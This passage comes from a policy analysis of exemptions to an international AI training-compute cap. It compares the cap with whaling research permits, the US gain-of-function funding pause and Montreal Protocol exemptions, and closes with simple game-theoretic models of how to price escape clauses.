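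6 × (5×10^9) × (2×10^13) = 6×10^23 FLOP

which is under the cap. A developer who wanted a much larger model to train the one in the car could apply for an exemption.

National security is the hardest case because a government can refuse to let anyone check whether the chips are used for the stated purpose. A rule like paragraph 14 would require the government to declare a number of chips, withdraw them from monitoring for an agreed period, and return them afterwards. The declaration would at least put an upper limit on the compute. At the speed assumed for the health consortium, one H100 performs about 1.3×10^22 operations in a year. A defence ministry that withdrew 10,000 of them for a year could train a model with more than 100 times the 10^24 FLOP cap. To keep a year of secret training within the cap, the rule would have to limit the withdrawal to about 80 chips.

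No major military would find 80 chips worth negotiating for, and a larger allowance would exempt the training runs that rival governments fear most. Returning the chips also wouldn't undo the training. Inspectors can weigh uranium when it comes back from a submarine, but a defense ministry would still have the model after returning the chips, and could give a copy to the company that trained it.

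## Exemptions granted by an interested party

A defence ministry that withdraws chips from monitoring is exempting itself. A government that rules on someone else's request can have a less obvious conflict of interest, because it may host the laboratory, pay for its research and plan to use the model. Governments have had the same conflict over whaling for research and, in the United States, over funding for risky experiments on viruses.

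### Research permits for whaling

The 1946 whaling convention lets each member government permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Article VIII, which the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) sets out in full, lets the government choose the number of whales and any other conditions, and exempts the hunt from the convention's limits. The government must report the permit to the International Whaling Commission (IWC), where member states set catch limits, and the permit holder may sell the meat.

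The IWC's Scientific Committee reviews proposed permits before governments issue them, but it can only comment. No one but the issuing government can refuse a permit.

Article VIII mattered little until 1982, when the IWC voted to end commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. Japan objected, which freed it from the ban under the convention. Its ships took 1,941 minke whales in the Antarctic in 1985/86, according to the IWC. Japan withdrew the objection in 1986, after the United States threatened its access to fishing grounds. WWF's *Total Whales Killed in Whaling Operations Since the IWC Whaling Moratorium* (2007) lists Japan's Antarctic minke catch under "objection" for 1986/87 and under "scientific permit" for 1987/88.

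Japan killed 840 whales under permit in the 31 years before the moratorium, about 27 a year. WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures* counts 8,715 minke whales killed in the Antarctic alone over roughly the next two decades, about 400 a year. Part of the increase has an innocent explanation, since scientists could no longer collect samples from commercial catches. But other governments also turned to permits at once. In 1986/87 South Korea took 69 minke whales under permit and Iceland took 116 fin and sei whales. Iceland exported most of the products to Japan, although the IWC had agreed that they should be mainly for local consumption, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by groups that campaign against whaling.

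### The 2014 judgment

Japan ran two research programmes in the Antarctic, JARPA and its successor JARPA II.

| | JARPA (1987–2005) | JARPA II (from 2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly target for minke whales | 300, later 400 | 850 |
| Yearly target for other species | None | 50 fin whales, 50 humpbacks |
| Whales killed | Over 6,700 minke whales | About 3,600 minke whales and 18 fin whales by the time of the judgment |

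Japan sent the JARPA II plan to the Scientific Committee in March 2005 and began whaling in November, more than a year before the committee completed its final review of JARPA. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010. Japan replied that the court had no power to judge the character of its permits, according to *Australia v. Japan*, a note from the American Society of International Law.

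The court disagreed. It held that a government has discretion to refuse a permit or attach conditions, but that whether the killing is for scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The judges asked first whether the programme involved research, and then whether its design and the number of whales killed were reasonable for its stated objectives. They declined to define science or to rate the importance of the research. They also ignored any private motives officials had, because the stated research had to justify the programme by itself. Japan could sell the meat, but it couldn't kill extra whales to fund the research.

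JARPA II passed the first part of this test but failed the second. Its objectives overlapped heavily with JARPA's, yet its target for minke whales was twice as high. The court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by making more use of biopsies and other non-lethal methods. By Japan's own calculations, the samples of fin whales and humpbacks were too small to be useful. Japan caught only 103 minke whales in 2012/13 and said that catches far below the target could still give meaningful results, which made it hard to explain why the permits still allowed 850. Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme, and neither addressed its objectives.

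The judges ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits fell outside Article VIII, and ordered Japan to revoke them. Japan had therefore broken the moratorium every year since 2005, although the judges also found, by 13 to 3, that it had met its duty to submit the plan for review.

The court's comparison of scale with purpose would suit a compute cap well. Reviewers can see that a safety experiment needs only a quarter of the FLOP requested without deciding whether the experiment is important. The court's rule about money would also apply. A developer might want a larger model than its experiment requires because customers would pay for the larger one, and an exemption shouldn't cover the difference. Review would have to be much faster, though, because the court ruled more than eight years after JARPA II began, and the health consortium's run would take 36 days.

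### After the judgment

In September 2014 the IWC passed a non-binding resolution asking governments to issue no further research permits until the Scientific Committee had reviewed the programme against the court's criteria and the commission had considered the committee's report. An expert panel then examined the proposal for Japan's next Antarctic programme and concluded that it hadn't demonstrated a need to kill whales. Japan submitted more analysis and issued the permits anyway, for 333 minke whales a year from the 2015/16 season. That was 60 percent below the JARPA II target, but more than three times the catch in 2012/13.

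Japan also told the United Nations in October 2015 that it no longer accepted the court's jurisdiction over disputes about living marine resources, which closed the route Australia had used. In 2016 the IWC created a working group to consider the Scientific Committee's reviews of research permits, but each government kept the power to issue permits.

In 2018 the commission rejected a Japanese proposal to resume commercial whaling. Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic at the same time, which ended its research permits there five years after it lost the case.

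### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it is harmless, but some experiments could make a virus deadlier or help it spread. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu in government laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better able to spread between them through the air. The pause covered only federal funding, so it was much narrower than a treaty, but it stopped experiments in advance because of what they might create, as a compute cap would.

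The pause's exemptions, called exceptions, came from the agencies that funded the research. An agency head could grant one by determining in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security" (U.S. Government, 2014). A scientist seeking an exception would start by contacting the official who already handled the grant. In unclear cases, the funding agency also decided whether an experiment fell under the pause.

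The main funder was the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which initially identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. Within two months it had exempted seven studies. Five used mice to study MERS and two concerned flu, according to KRCU Public Radio's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014). The MERS scientists wanted to adapt the virus to make mice ill so that they could test vaccines and drugs. At a public meeting they argued that their changes would probably make the virus worse only for mice. Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of earlier bird flu experiments, found this convincing. The next day, the scientists heard that they could continue.

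This argument showed that the experiments were probably safe, but the test in the written rule was whether they were urgent. A treatment for MERS may well have been urgent too. But NIH's public confirmation of the seven exceptions, as reported at the time, included no reasons, so outsiders couldn't tell which argument had succeeded. Outsiders knew even less about the two flu studies.

The pause was meant to last one year but lasted three. NIH director Francis Collins told reporters that it stopped 21 projects in that time and that NIH funded 10 of them through exceptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. He described the permanent review that followed as "just a way of regularizing the process".

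Decisions about scope may have mattered as much as the exceptions. In 2016 an internal NIH committee let proposed coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology go ahead although some members had concerns, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group, but the US government's answers confirm that funders had the power to decide scope. A compute cap would leave less room for such decisions because a training run is either above or below a number, provided that somebody other than the host government writes the rules for counting compute.

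NIH also managed the inquiry into what should replace the pause. It ran the office that supported the government's biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, and hired the contractor that assessed the risks. A draft of the NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) nevertheless criticised that assessment. The contractor had compared the risk of modified flu viruses with the risk of the 1918 pandemic strain, which is so dangerous that almost any modification looks minor beside it. An AI developer could likewise make the risk of its proposed model look minor by comparing it with the most capable model in existence, so the reviewers should choose the comparison.

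It is hard to tell how much NIH's interest in the research affected its decisions. Ten exceptions out of 21 looks generous for a test of urgent necessity. But Inglesby had no stake in the MERS work and supported it, so an independent body might have approved at least those five studies.

### Moving the decision away from the funder

From December 2017, a group in the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, reviewed the most dangerous proposals after NIH had found them scientifically sound. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* summarises the group's eight criteria. For example, reviewers had to find that the benefits justified the risks and that the laboratory could work safely. Applicants also had to show that no safer method would answer the research question equally well.

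The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch saw a flaw in that last criterion. If a scientist asks whether one particular strain of flu could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so the criterion "will always be satisfied". Lipsitch thought the answer wouldn't be very useful, since every natural strain is different. An applicant for a training run could meet the criterion in the same way, by asking how a model trained with exactly 2.5×10^24 FLOP behaves. Reviewers should ask why anyone needs the answer before they ask whether a smaller run could provide it.

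The department's group reviewed only four projects, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a record kept by the department's preparedness agency. In 2018 it accepted two flu projects with changes, and NIH released the money in 2019, more than four years after the pause had stopped the work. The other two projects were referred in 2019 and 2024, and the group found their risky parts unacceptable. The approval rate of one half is about the same as during the pause, but four cases are too few to conclude much from, and the two accepted projects had not received exceptions earlier. The group also saw only what the funder referred to it. The department doesn't publish information about the rejected proposals, so scientists can't learn from the refusals.

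In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed the projects that might count as such research, then removed the ones they themselves judged not to be dangerous. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for a pause, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

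Overruling the staff had a downside. The government suspended 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, and they were still on hold in September 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the suspended antibody research had no direct connection with a pathogen. The institute's staff may have been protecting research they liked, but they also knew what the experiments involved.

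The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released in July 2026, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, with no exceptions. If a project might meet the definition, a single independent body reviews it and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable, but the funding agency still makes the decision. After consulting the White House, agency heads can request a faster review for a declared emergency or for research critical to national security. The independent body still carries out that review, whereas in 2014 an agency head could approve such work alone.

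The ban is less absolute than it looks, because the definition covers only research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and, under a footnote, reviewers are to weigh the benefits for new medicines against those consequences. A sufficiently useful experiment might therefore not count as dangerous. Since there is no exemption, reviewers weigh the benefits when they apply the definition, which is harder for outsiders to see. Lipsitch, who favours stricter control, told reporters that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict.

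Each year, the independent body may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that their work raised no concern. This is the best idea in the policy because it lets someone other than the funder find projects that never reached review. NIH said in July that agencies had 90 days to set up the body, which put the deadline in mid-October. In early December, ASPR still wrote on its page that it would provide details later, and the suspension continues until the body exists.

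### National grants, international decisions and vetoes

A national authority has advantages in judging a training run because it can compel a company to hand over code, punish false statements, protect secrets and act within days. But the host country gets most of the benefits of an exempted run, including taxes, prestige and perhaps military use, while a dangerous model could harm everyone. If each government could exempt its own laboratories, developers would also have a reason to move to whichever country approved exemptions most readily.

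An international body still has a conflict of interest if it wants the model for itself, as the proposed laboratory MAGIC would. The body that decides on exemptions shouldn't train models or receive income from organizations that do.

The remaining option is to let governments propose exemptions for their own laboratories and let other governments block them. How well this works depends on the number of votes required. Suppose five governments vote, the host government always votes yes, and each of the others independently approves 10 percent of dangerous requests and 90 percent of safe ones.

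| Who must approve | Dangerous requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| The host alone | 100% | 100% |
| The host and three of the other four | 0.4% | 95% |
| All five | 0.01% | 66% |

The host's bias does little harm if three of the other four must also agree. Requiring all five to agree would make dangerous approvals even rarer, but it would refuse a third of safe requests, and a rival that always voted no could block all of them. Requiring the host and only three of the other four to agree would still approve 73 percent of safe requests, even if one of the four were such a rival.

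Real votes wouldn't be this independent. All the states would read the same expert report and could repeat its mistakes, and the host could promise its allies access to the model. The states should therefore be free to refuse a run the reviewers recommend, but not to approve one they oppose or can't assess. This would also limit vote trading, which is the main danger in the later version of MIRI's draft. In that version, only the United States and China are on the council, so each could let the other's runs pass in return for the same favour.

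A vote also has to come before training starts. If national grants took effect at once and other states could object later, the rule would have the same flaw as Article VIII, even if a court ruled on objections faster. The host government should keep the right to refuse a run on its own territory, whatever the other states decide.

The host government will usually have an interest, which it should declare, as individual experts do. Each application should list what the government has paid towards the run, its contracts with the developer, and any access to the model it expects, including for military use. Where a ministry runs the laboratory, another country's experts should check the application before it goes forward, because otherwise the government would be screening its own application.

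The strongest evidence of need in the consortium's application was the drug regulators' statement that they would act on the model's predictions. If those regulators belong to a government that is paying for the run, the statement comes partly from the applicant. The reviewers should also ask regulators in countries with no stake in the consortium whether they would act on the predictions, and should do so before those regulators see the host's answer.

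## What happened to the limits on CFCs and methyl bromide

The Montreal Protocol had two systems of reviewed exemptions, essential uses and critical uses, and the exempted quantities in both fell to zero. They fell even though the governments that decided on the exemptions often had growers or manufacturers of their own to protect, which could have led them to let exemptions grow until the limit meant little. It is harder to establish how much of the fall the review caused.

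### CFCs, 1996 to 2015

Almost all the CFCs exempted as essential uses went into inhalers. The Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* gives these totals, in tonnes:

| Year | Approved | Year | Approved | Year | Approved | Year | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 | 2001 | 6,793 | 2006 | 2,039 | 2011 | 1,263 |
| 1997 | 13,531 | 2002 | 7,134 | 2007 | 1,928 | 2012 | 908 |
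| 1998 | 11,989 | 2003 | 7,049 | 2008 | 937 | 2013 | 696 |
| 1999 | 9,882 | 2004 | 7,720 | 2009 | 682 | 2014 | 532 |
| 2000 | 8,367 | 2005 | 3,321 | 2010 | 2,488 | 2015 | 258 |

The amount fell by 98 percent overall, but it rose in three of the years. The increase in 2002 was small. The European Union's allowance rose from 2,579 tonnes to 3,928 in 2004, then fell to 1,030 in 2005. The total fell by 57 percent between 2004 and 2005. Governments had until mid-2005 to submit plans for ending the use of CFCs in salbutamol inhalers, so the finished plans can't explain that drop, although companies may have expected them.

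The largest increase in exemptions came in 2010, when the CFC ban began to apply to developing countries. Nine of these countries received exemptions for 2,064 tonnes that year, according to the country figures in the Ozone Secretariat's *Essential-use exemptions approved by the Meetings of the Parties*. Industrialised countries' exemptions kept falling, from 682 tonnes to 424. India received 344 tonnes for 2010 and nothing afterwards, and by 2013 China was the only developing country still receiving an exemption.

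The last CFC exemptions, for 2015, allowed 182.61 tonnes for Chinese inhalers and 75 tonnes for Russia's space industry. China also received exemptions for carbon tetrachloride, which its laboratories used to test water for oil. The last of these, for 2018, allowed 65 tonnes.

*Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs* (2016), from the United Nations technology centre APCTT, reports that the use of inhaled therapy doubled in 20 years. When the exemptions began, hundreds of millions of patients had no CFC-free inhaler, and by 2016 affordable ones existed for every inhaled treatment. Better substitutes, rather than falling demand, must account for most of the decline. The Secretariat's tables don't list what governments requested, so we can't tell from them how much the reviewers cut.

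### Methyl bromide, 2005 to 2025

The record for methyl bromide includes both requests and approvals. These figures for industrialised countries, in tonnes, come from the 2024 report by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel:

| Year | Requested | Approved | Share approved | Approved for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 86% | 9,553 |
| 2006 | 15,618 | 13,418 | 86% | 8,082 |
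| 2007 | 10,678 | 9,161 | 86% | 6,749 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 84% | 5,356 |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 84% | 4,262 |
| 2010 | 4,044 | 3,867 | 96% | 3,235 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 80% | 2,055 |
| 2012 | 1,460 | 1,261 | 86% | 994 |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 | 82% | 562 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 100% | 442 |
| 2015 | 412 | 412 | 100% | 377 |
| 2016 | 270 | 270 | 100% | 235 |

The United States asked for an exemption for 3.24 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2017 and received none. From then until 2023, Australia and Canada together received exemptions for about 34 tonnes a year. Australia received none after that, and Canada's exemption shrank to 3.857 tonnes for 2024 and 2.85 tonnes for 2025.

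Over the whole period, the Parties approved about 60,000 of the 70,000 tonnes that industrialised countries requested, or 86 percent. They approved 88 percent of the amount the United States requested, close to the figure of about 90 percent in EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*.

Developing countries had until 2015 to phase out methyl bromide. Four of them, Argentina, China, Mexico and South Africa, then applied for critical-use exemptions. They received 333 tonnes for 2015 and 388 for 2016. The amounts then fell every year to 9.65 tonnes for 2022, and South Africa received a final 19 tonnes for 2023. The Parties approved about 75 percent of what these countries requested, noticeably less than the share they approved for industrialised countries. The reviewers may have become stricter, or the alternatives may have improved.

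TEAP's figures contain some errors, but they don't change the trend. The printed total of developing countries' requests for 2016 is 412 tonnes, which leaves out South Africa's 82. A chart in the same report shows industrialised countries' approvals for 2010 as 3,572 tonnes instead of 3,867. According to the tables, Australia requested 14.49 tonnes for 2023 and received 28.98, which probably means somebody entered a figure in the wrong column.

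Canada submitted the last critical-use nomination in 2024, for use in 2025. The latest approval in the Ozone Secretariat's *Critical-use exemptions approved by Meetings of the Parties* dates from the 2024 meeting in Bangkok. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026) says that no nominations arrived in 2026, but it incorrectly dates the last one to 2025.

### The American request for 2005

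The first round nearly broke down because the United States wanted more methyl bromide after the ban than the treaty had allowed it before. Industrialised countries had to cut production by 70 percent by 2003, CBS News reported at the time. The United States had a baseline of about 25,500 tonnes, so it was allowed roughly 7,650. For 2005, when the limit was supposed to be zero, it initially requested 9,921 tonnes, or 39 percent of the baseline.

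According to PANNA, a group that campaigns against pesticides, David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council said that all American users together had used 15 percent less methyl bromide in 2003 than the supposedly critical users were to get in 2005. U.S. officials had stressed in their original request, the *2003 Nomination for a Critical Use Exemption for Methyl Bromide* (2003), that the country had kept its consumption below the treaty's limits and remained committed to finding alternatives.

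The Parties met in Nairobi in November 2003. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *MOP-15 Highlights* (2003) reported that a negotiating group on methyl bromide worked through the afternoon and evening of the 13th without agreeing. India Environment Portal's *The US and the EU clash again* (2003) reported that the United States had warned it might overrule the treaty if it didn't get its way. That warning is stronger than the American statement about a "fragile coalition" that Gareau quotes from the recordings.

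The review was also unfinished. MBTOC had merely "noted" 47 nominations, which covered 10,514 tonnes. It had accepted the governments' word that alternatives would fail in these cases but couldn't work out why. Waiting until the extraordinary meeting in March 2004 gave governments time to send more evidence. By then the committee had recommended 44 of the 47, wholly or in part, for 8,511 tonnes, according to UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004).

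At that meeting the United States proposed exemptions for three years at once, while the European Community wanted amounts that fell every year. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004) describes the compromise, a "double cap" that limited use and new production separately. American growers could use 8,942 tonnes in 2005, as the experts had recommended, but the country could produce or import only 7,659 tonnes, or 30 percent of its baseline, the same limit as before the ban. The other 1,283 tonnes had to come from stocks. The Parties approved exemptions for one year only and postponed a decision on longer ones.

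The American proposal gives a rough idea of what a three-year deal would have allowed, in tonnes:

| Year | US proposal of March 2004 | Total the US requested | Total the Parties approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,446 | 10,754 | 9,553 |
| 2006 | 8,943 | 9,386 | 8,082 |
| 2007 | 8,425 | 7,418 | 6,749 |

The final amount for 2005 slightly exceeded the March proposal because the Parties approved more later in 2004, so PANNA's (2004) claim that the meeting had rebuffed the American demands is hardly true for that year. But the United States received 861 tonnes less than it had proposed for 2006, and 1,676 tonnes less for 2007. About 1,000 tonnes of the 2007 difference arose because the United States asked for less, and the rest because the Parties approved less than it asked for. American users might not have bought the full amount under a three-year deal, but these reductions are still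 the best evidence in the record that having to apply every year made a difference.

The dispute also led the Parties to postpone a decision on further cuts in developing countries. The European Community wanted these countries to cut their methyl bromide by 60 percent by 2007 and 95 percent by 2012. Several of them refused to consider further cuts until they knew how much industrialised countries would exempt. They said they couldn't persuade their farmers to give up methyl bromide early while competitors elsewhere were using more of it.

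### The stocks behind the request

American companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004, enough for about 16 months at the rate of use approved for 2005. According to TEAP, EPA reported this figure on its website in September 2006, after the Parties had settled the amounts for both 2005 and 2006. At the March 2004 meeting, an environmental group said recent data suggested stocks of more than 40 percent of the American baseline, or over 10,000 tonnes. Delegates nevertheless removed a reference to stockpiles from the preamble to their decision on conditions, although the decision on quantities still mentioned stocks.

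Some of the stockpiled methyl bromide may have been meant for quarantine fumigation or export. But if growers could have used even half of it, the United States would have needed about 3,100 tonnes of new supply for its critical uses in 2005, instead of 7,613.

### Why the requests fell

Approvals fell mainly because governments asked for less. Requests from industrialised countries dropped by 96 percent between 2005 and 2013, while the share approved stayed between 80 and 96 percent. Approvals would have fallen by almost as much if the Parties had granted every request in full.

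The reviewers' cuts could have built up over time if each year's request started from the previous year's approval. Suppose that every cut from 2005 to 2012 carried over in full and that nothing else changed. Multiplying the first request by the eight yearly shares gives

18,704 × 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.96 × 0.80 × 0.86 ≈ 5,500 tonnes

for 2013, when the actual request was 741. Even this calculation flatters the review. EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* says that each round took up to three years, so governments often had to prepare a new request before they knew the result of the last one.

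Other evidence also suggests the review was fairly lenient. The Ozone Secretariat's *Summary of issues on the agenda* (2004) explains that most early reductions brought doses into line with the committee's standards. The experts admitted giving the first applicants the benefit of the doubt and promised to evaluate future applications strictly. Nine governments, including the United States, told them not to apply any standard that the Parties hadn't endorsed. The share approved was 86 percent for each of the first three years.

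An exchange over Californian strawberries shows the pressure the committee was under. At the March meeting, a growers' representative called the recommended amount too low and asked for 1,542 tonnes. According to UNEP's record, the committee's co-chair immediately agreed with him. The European Community objected that other growers had no one at the meeting to ask for more, and the co-chair said he had only repeated the number. The Parties sent the Californian request back to the committee but granted Spain an additional amount for its strawberries.

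In 2005, users in the European Union had permission for 4,393 tonnes but used 2,530, so the approved amount didn't limit their use. A stricter decision by the Parties would have changed little there unless it cut that amount by more than 40 percent.

The review may still have discouraged weak applications. Governments that expected hard questions could have rejected some growers' applications themselves, which would appear in the international figures only as a smaller request. EPA's screening may have had some of this effect, since it told growers what evidence they would have to respond to.

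Better substitutes explain much of the change. Californian strawberry growers said in 2004 that they already used alternatives on more than 30 percent of their land. Vegetable growers in the south-eastern United States adopted barrier films on over 20,000 hectares within a few years, and these films also made the substitute fumigants work better at lower doses. But people didn't always use an available substitute. TEAP listed "procrastination" and inconvenience among the reasons for the first nominations.

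Substitutes alone also can't explain why countries stopped using methyl bromide at such different times. The European Community, like the United States, used it to grow strawberries, tomatoes and peppers, and in the first round Italy and Spain together requested about 4,000 tonnes. For 2009 the Community requested nothing, while the United States still requested 4,958 tonnes. Soils, pests and registered pesticides differed between countries, but governments also differed in how determined they were to end the use.

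National regulation could increase or reduce the demand for exemptions. The experts had to recommend many early nominations because national or local rules prohibited the alternatives, as Prince Edward Island's rules later did. Stricter rules on methyl bromide itself sometimes came too late to explain the decline. Canada's regulator cancelled its use for soil fumigation in 2025, according to *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?*, but Canada had already promised to stop applying for exemptions.

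Drawing down stocks could have hidden some continuing use, as TEAP warns, but the stocks were too small to explain the whole trend. If American growers had kept needing 9,553 tonnes a year from 2006 to 2014, they would have needed about 86,000 tonnes in total. The Parties approved 31,700 tonnes, and the 9,974 tonnes left in American inventories in 2005 would have covered at most 18 percent of the gap. Growers who had only been relying on stocks would also have had to apply again when the stocks ran out, but American requests never recovered.

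Fear of embarrassment is harder to test. At the 2004 meeting, 40 countries and the European Community declared that they firmly intended to keep reducing critical uses until they could close the exemption. Among the applicants, the European Community, Japan and Switzerland signed, and their combined requests fell by 92 percent between 2005 and 2009. The United States, Israel, Australia, Canada and New Zealand didn't sign, and their combined requests fell by 53 percent. The declaration may have made it awkward for signatories to keep asking, but countries that already expected to stop also had less reason to refuse to sign. The United States received the most criticism, including a lawsuit against EPA, and took until 2017 to reach zero.

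The limits probably fell mainly because the ban and better substitutes reduced demand, at a speed that depended heavily on each government. Because users had to apply for exemptions every year, lower demand led to lower limits. The experts' own cuts probably mattered less.

### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody set up a controlled comparison to measure the effect of review. Such a study would compare growers who had to justify their exemption every year with growers who got one without review, where both groups had the same crops, pests and substitutes and were under the same ban.

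The obvious comparison is with quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation, which is not reviewed. These uses of methyl bromide fell only from about 12,000 tonnes in 2006 to 8,000 in 2024, while reviewed uses fell to zero. So the world was not simply giving up methyl bromide because it was poisonous or outdated. The comparison also shows that substitutes don't quickly replace a cheap chemical when nobody has to stop using it.

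This comparison doesn't show that review caused the difference, because quarantine fumigation had neither review nor a phase-out date. It compares a ban with reviewed exemptions to no ban at all. The two kinds of use also differed from the start, since quarantine treatments had fewer known alternatives and had to kill a larger share of the pests.

Developing countries provide a better test of what a ban can do without yearly review. Their deadline for phasing out methyl bromide was 2015, and they had no critical-use procedure before then. By that date they had replaced 91.5 percent of their controlled uses, largely through projects paid for by the treaty's fund and other donors. A deadline, money and known substitutes were enough to remove most of the use. But some of those substitutes were known because industrialised countries had spent ten years testing them, partly to support or replace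 their own applications for exemptions.

The closest thing to the missing comparison is between American plant nurseries, which fumigated soil without international review, and nurseries in other countries, which had to apply. But nobody can complete it without accurate figures for how much methyl bromide the American nurseries have used since 2009.

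## Why an exemption can hold an agreement together or undo it

Nobody can know what would have happened if the Parties to the Montreal Protocol had refused every methyl bromide exemption in 2004. Growers might have switched sooner, or the United States might have stopped cooperating. Whaling rules were at first too loose, because research permits placed little burden on Japan, and later too strict to keep Japan in the convention, which it left when it couldn't resume commercial hunting.

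Scholars of trade treaties have studied this problem in the design of escape clauses, which let a state temporarily suspend a promise without breaking or leaving the treaty. In *Making and Bending International Rules*, Pelc (2016) asks how to give governments the flexibility they need while preventing its abuse. Most of the answers concern the burden a state should bear for using an escape clause.

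### The price of an escape

George Downs and David Rocke (1995) modelled a trade agreement as a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do badly if both cheat. Governments can't predict how hard their own industries will press them for protection. Downs and Rocke argued that this uncertainty leads governments to agree on shorter punishments for cheating, and therefore to cooperate less than they could.

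*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) adds another option to the game. A government under pressure can break the rule openly, accept a penalty, and return to full compliance in the next period without facing retaliation. If the government would gain less from breaking the rule than it would lose to the penalty, it complies. If the gain is larger than the penalty, and the penalty is smaller than the value of staying in the agreement, it breaks the rule openly and accepts the penalty. If the gain and the penalty both exceed the value of staying, it cheats and the agreement collapses.

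The penalty for using an exemption should be high enough to deter routine use, but low enough that a government would rather accept it than leave the agreement. If the penalty is very low, the agreement lasts but restrains nobody. If it is very high, governments comply until one of them comes under unusual pressure, and then cooperation ends for good.

A government pays the penalty to preserve its reputation, so no international police force has to enforce payment. The treaty's institutions only need to tell the other governments that it has paid. Rosendorff and Milner also expect governments to sign more readily when they know they can escape a promise that turns out badly.

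The model counts a government as cooperating if it breaks the agreement's main rule but accepts the penalty, so an agreement can be perfectly durable in the model even if governments break that rule often. The model also assumes that the two countries are identical. If one government gives in to its industries more easily than the other, it will bargain for a lower penalty.

Helfer writes in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that easy escapes also give states that would prefer to comply less reason to spend money on compliance, since they may expect others to escape. But if escape is too hard, states may refuse to join, or may violate the treaty when compliance becomes unexpectedly expensive.

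Many arms control treaties have no escape clause, although some let a state withdraw after giving notice. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that escape clauses are missing because leaders face fewer domestic surprises over missiles than over imports. Another possible explanation is that some breaches would do more harm than any penalty could make up for.

### An exemption that does 6 units of harm

A small model with invented numbers shows how much depends on the harm. Suppose that in each period a party's gain from exceeding a limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and that exceeding it harms the other parties by 6. Only that party knows its gain. It may exceed the limit if it pays the others k.

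The party will pay whenever its gain is larger than k. This happens with probability (10 − k) ÷ 10, and its average gain in those cases is (10 + k) ÷ 2. The payment only moves value from one side to the other, so the average joint result per period is

((10 − k) ÷ 10) × ((10 + k) ÷ 2 − 6)

| Price k | How often the party exceeds the limit | Average joint result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −1.0 |
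| 2 | 80% | 0 |
| 6 | 40% | +0.8 |
| 8 | 20% | +0.6 |
| 10 | Never | 0 |

Suppose the other parties to an agreement lose 6 whenever one party exceeds the cap. Free exemptions are then worse than none, because the party will exceed the cap even when it gains only 1. A price of 6 works best because it equals the harm, so the party exceeds the cap only when it gains more than the others lose. Lawyers call the same idea efficient breach when one side of a contract breaks it and pays full damages.

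The table assumes that the party can't leave. Suppose instead that it can, and that staying in the agreement is worth 7 to it. Under a rigid limit it will leave whenever its gain exceeds 7, which is a 30 percent chance in each period. The chance that it has left within five periods is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83 percent

An exemption priced at 6 keeps the party in the agreement, since paying 6 is better than losing 7. A price of 8 doesn't help, because a party with a gain that large would rather leave than pay. So the price has to be above 2 to improve on a rigid limit that everyone obeys, and no higher than 7 to keep the party from leaving.

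That range shrinks if the party cares less about the future. A government that believes the next year will decide an AI race might value staying in the agreement at only 3. The price could then be no higher than 3, and at that price the party would exceed the limit 70 percent of the time.

### An exemption that does 20 units of harm

Now suppose that the others lose 20 when a party exceeds the limit, with everything else unchanged. The party never gains more than 10, so every exemption causes a joint loss of at least 10. The average joint result is −15 per period if exemptions are free and −4.8 at a price of 6. It reaches zero only when the price is so high that nobody pays it, so the best rule is a rigid limit that everyone obeys.

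But the party may still leave, and it would then exceed the limit in every period, at an average joint loss of 15. An exemption priced just under 7 would keep it in, and it would use the exemption in about 30 percent of periods, at an average loss of about 3.5. The exemption is then worth having only because the loss would be much larger if the party left.

This argument is easy to abuse. Any party that wants an exemption has a reason to threaten to leave, and the others can't tell whether the threat is sincere. Nobody could test the American warnings over methyl bromide, for example, without refusing the request. If the party would have stayed anyway, granting the exemption does 20 units of harm and prevents none.

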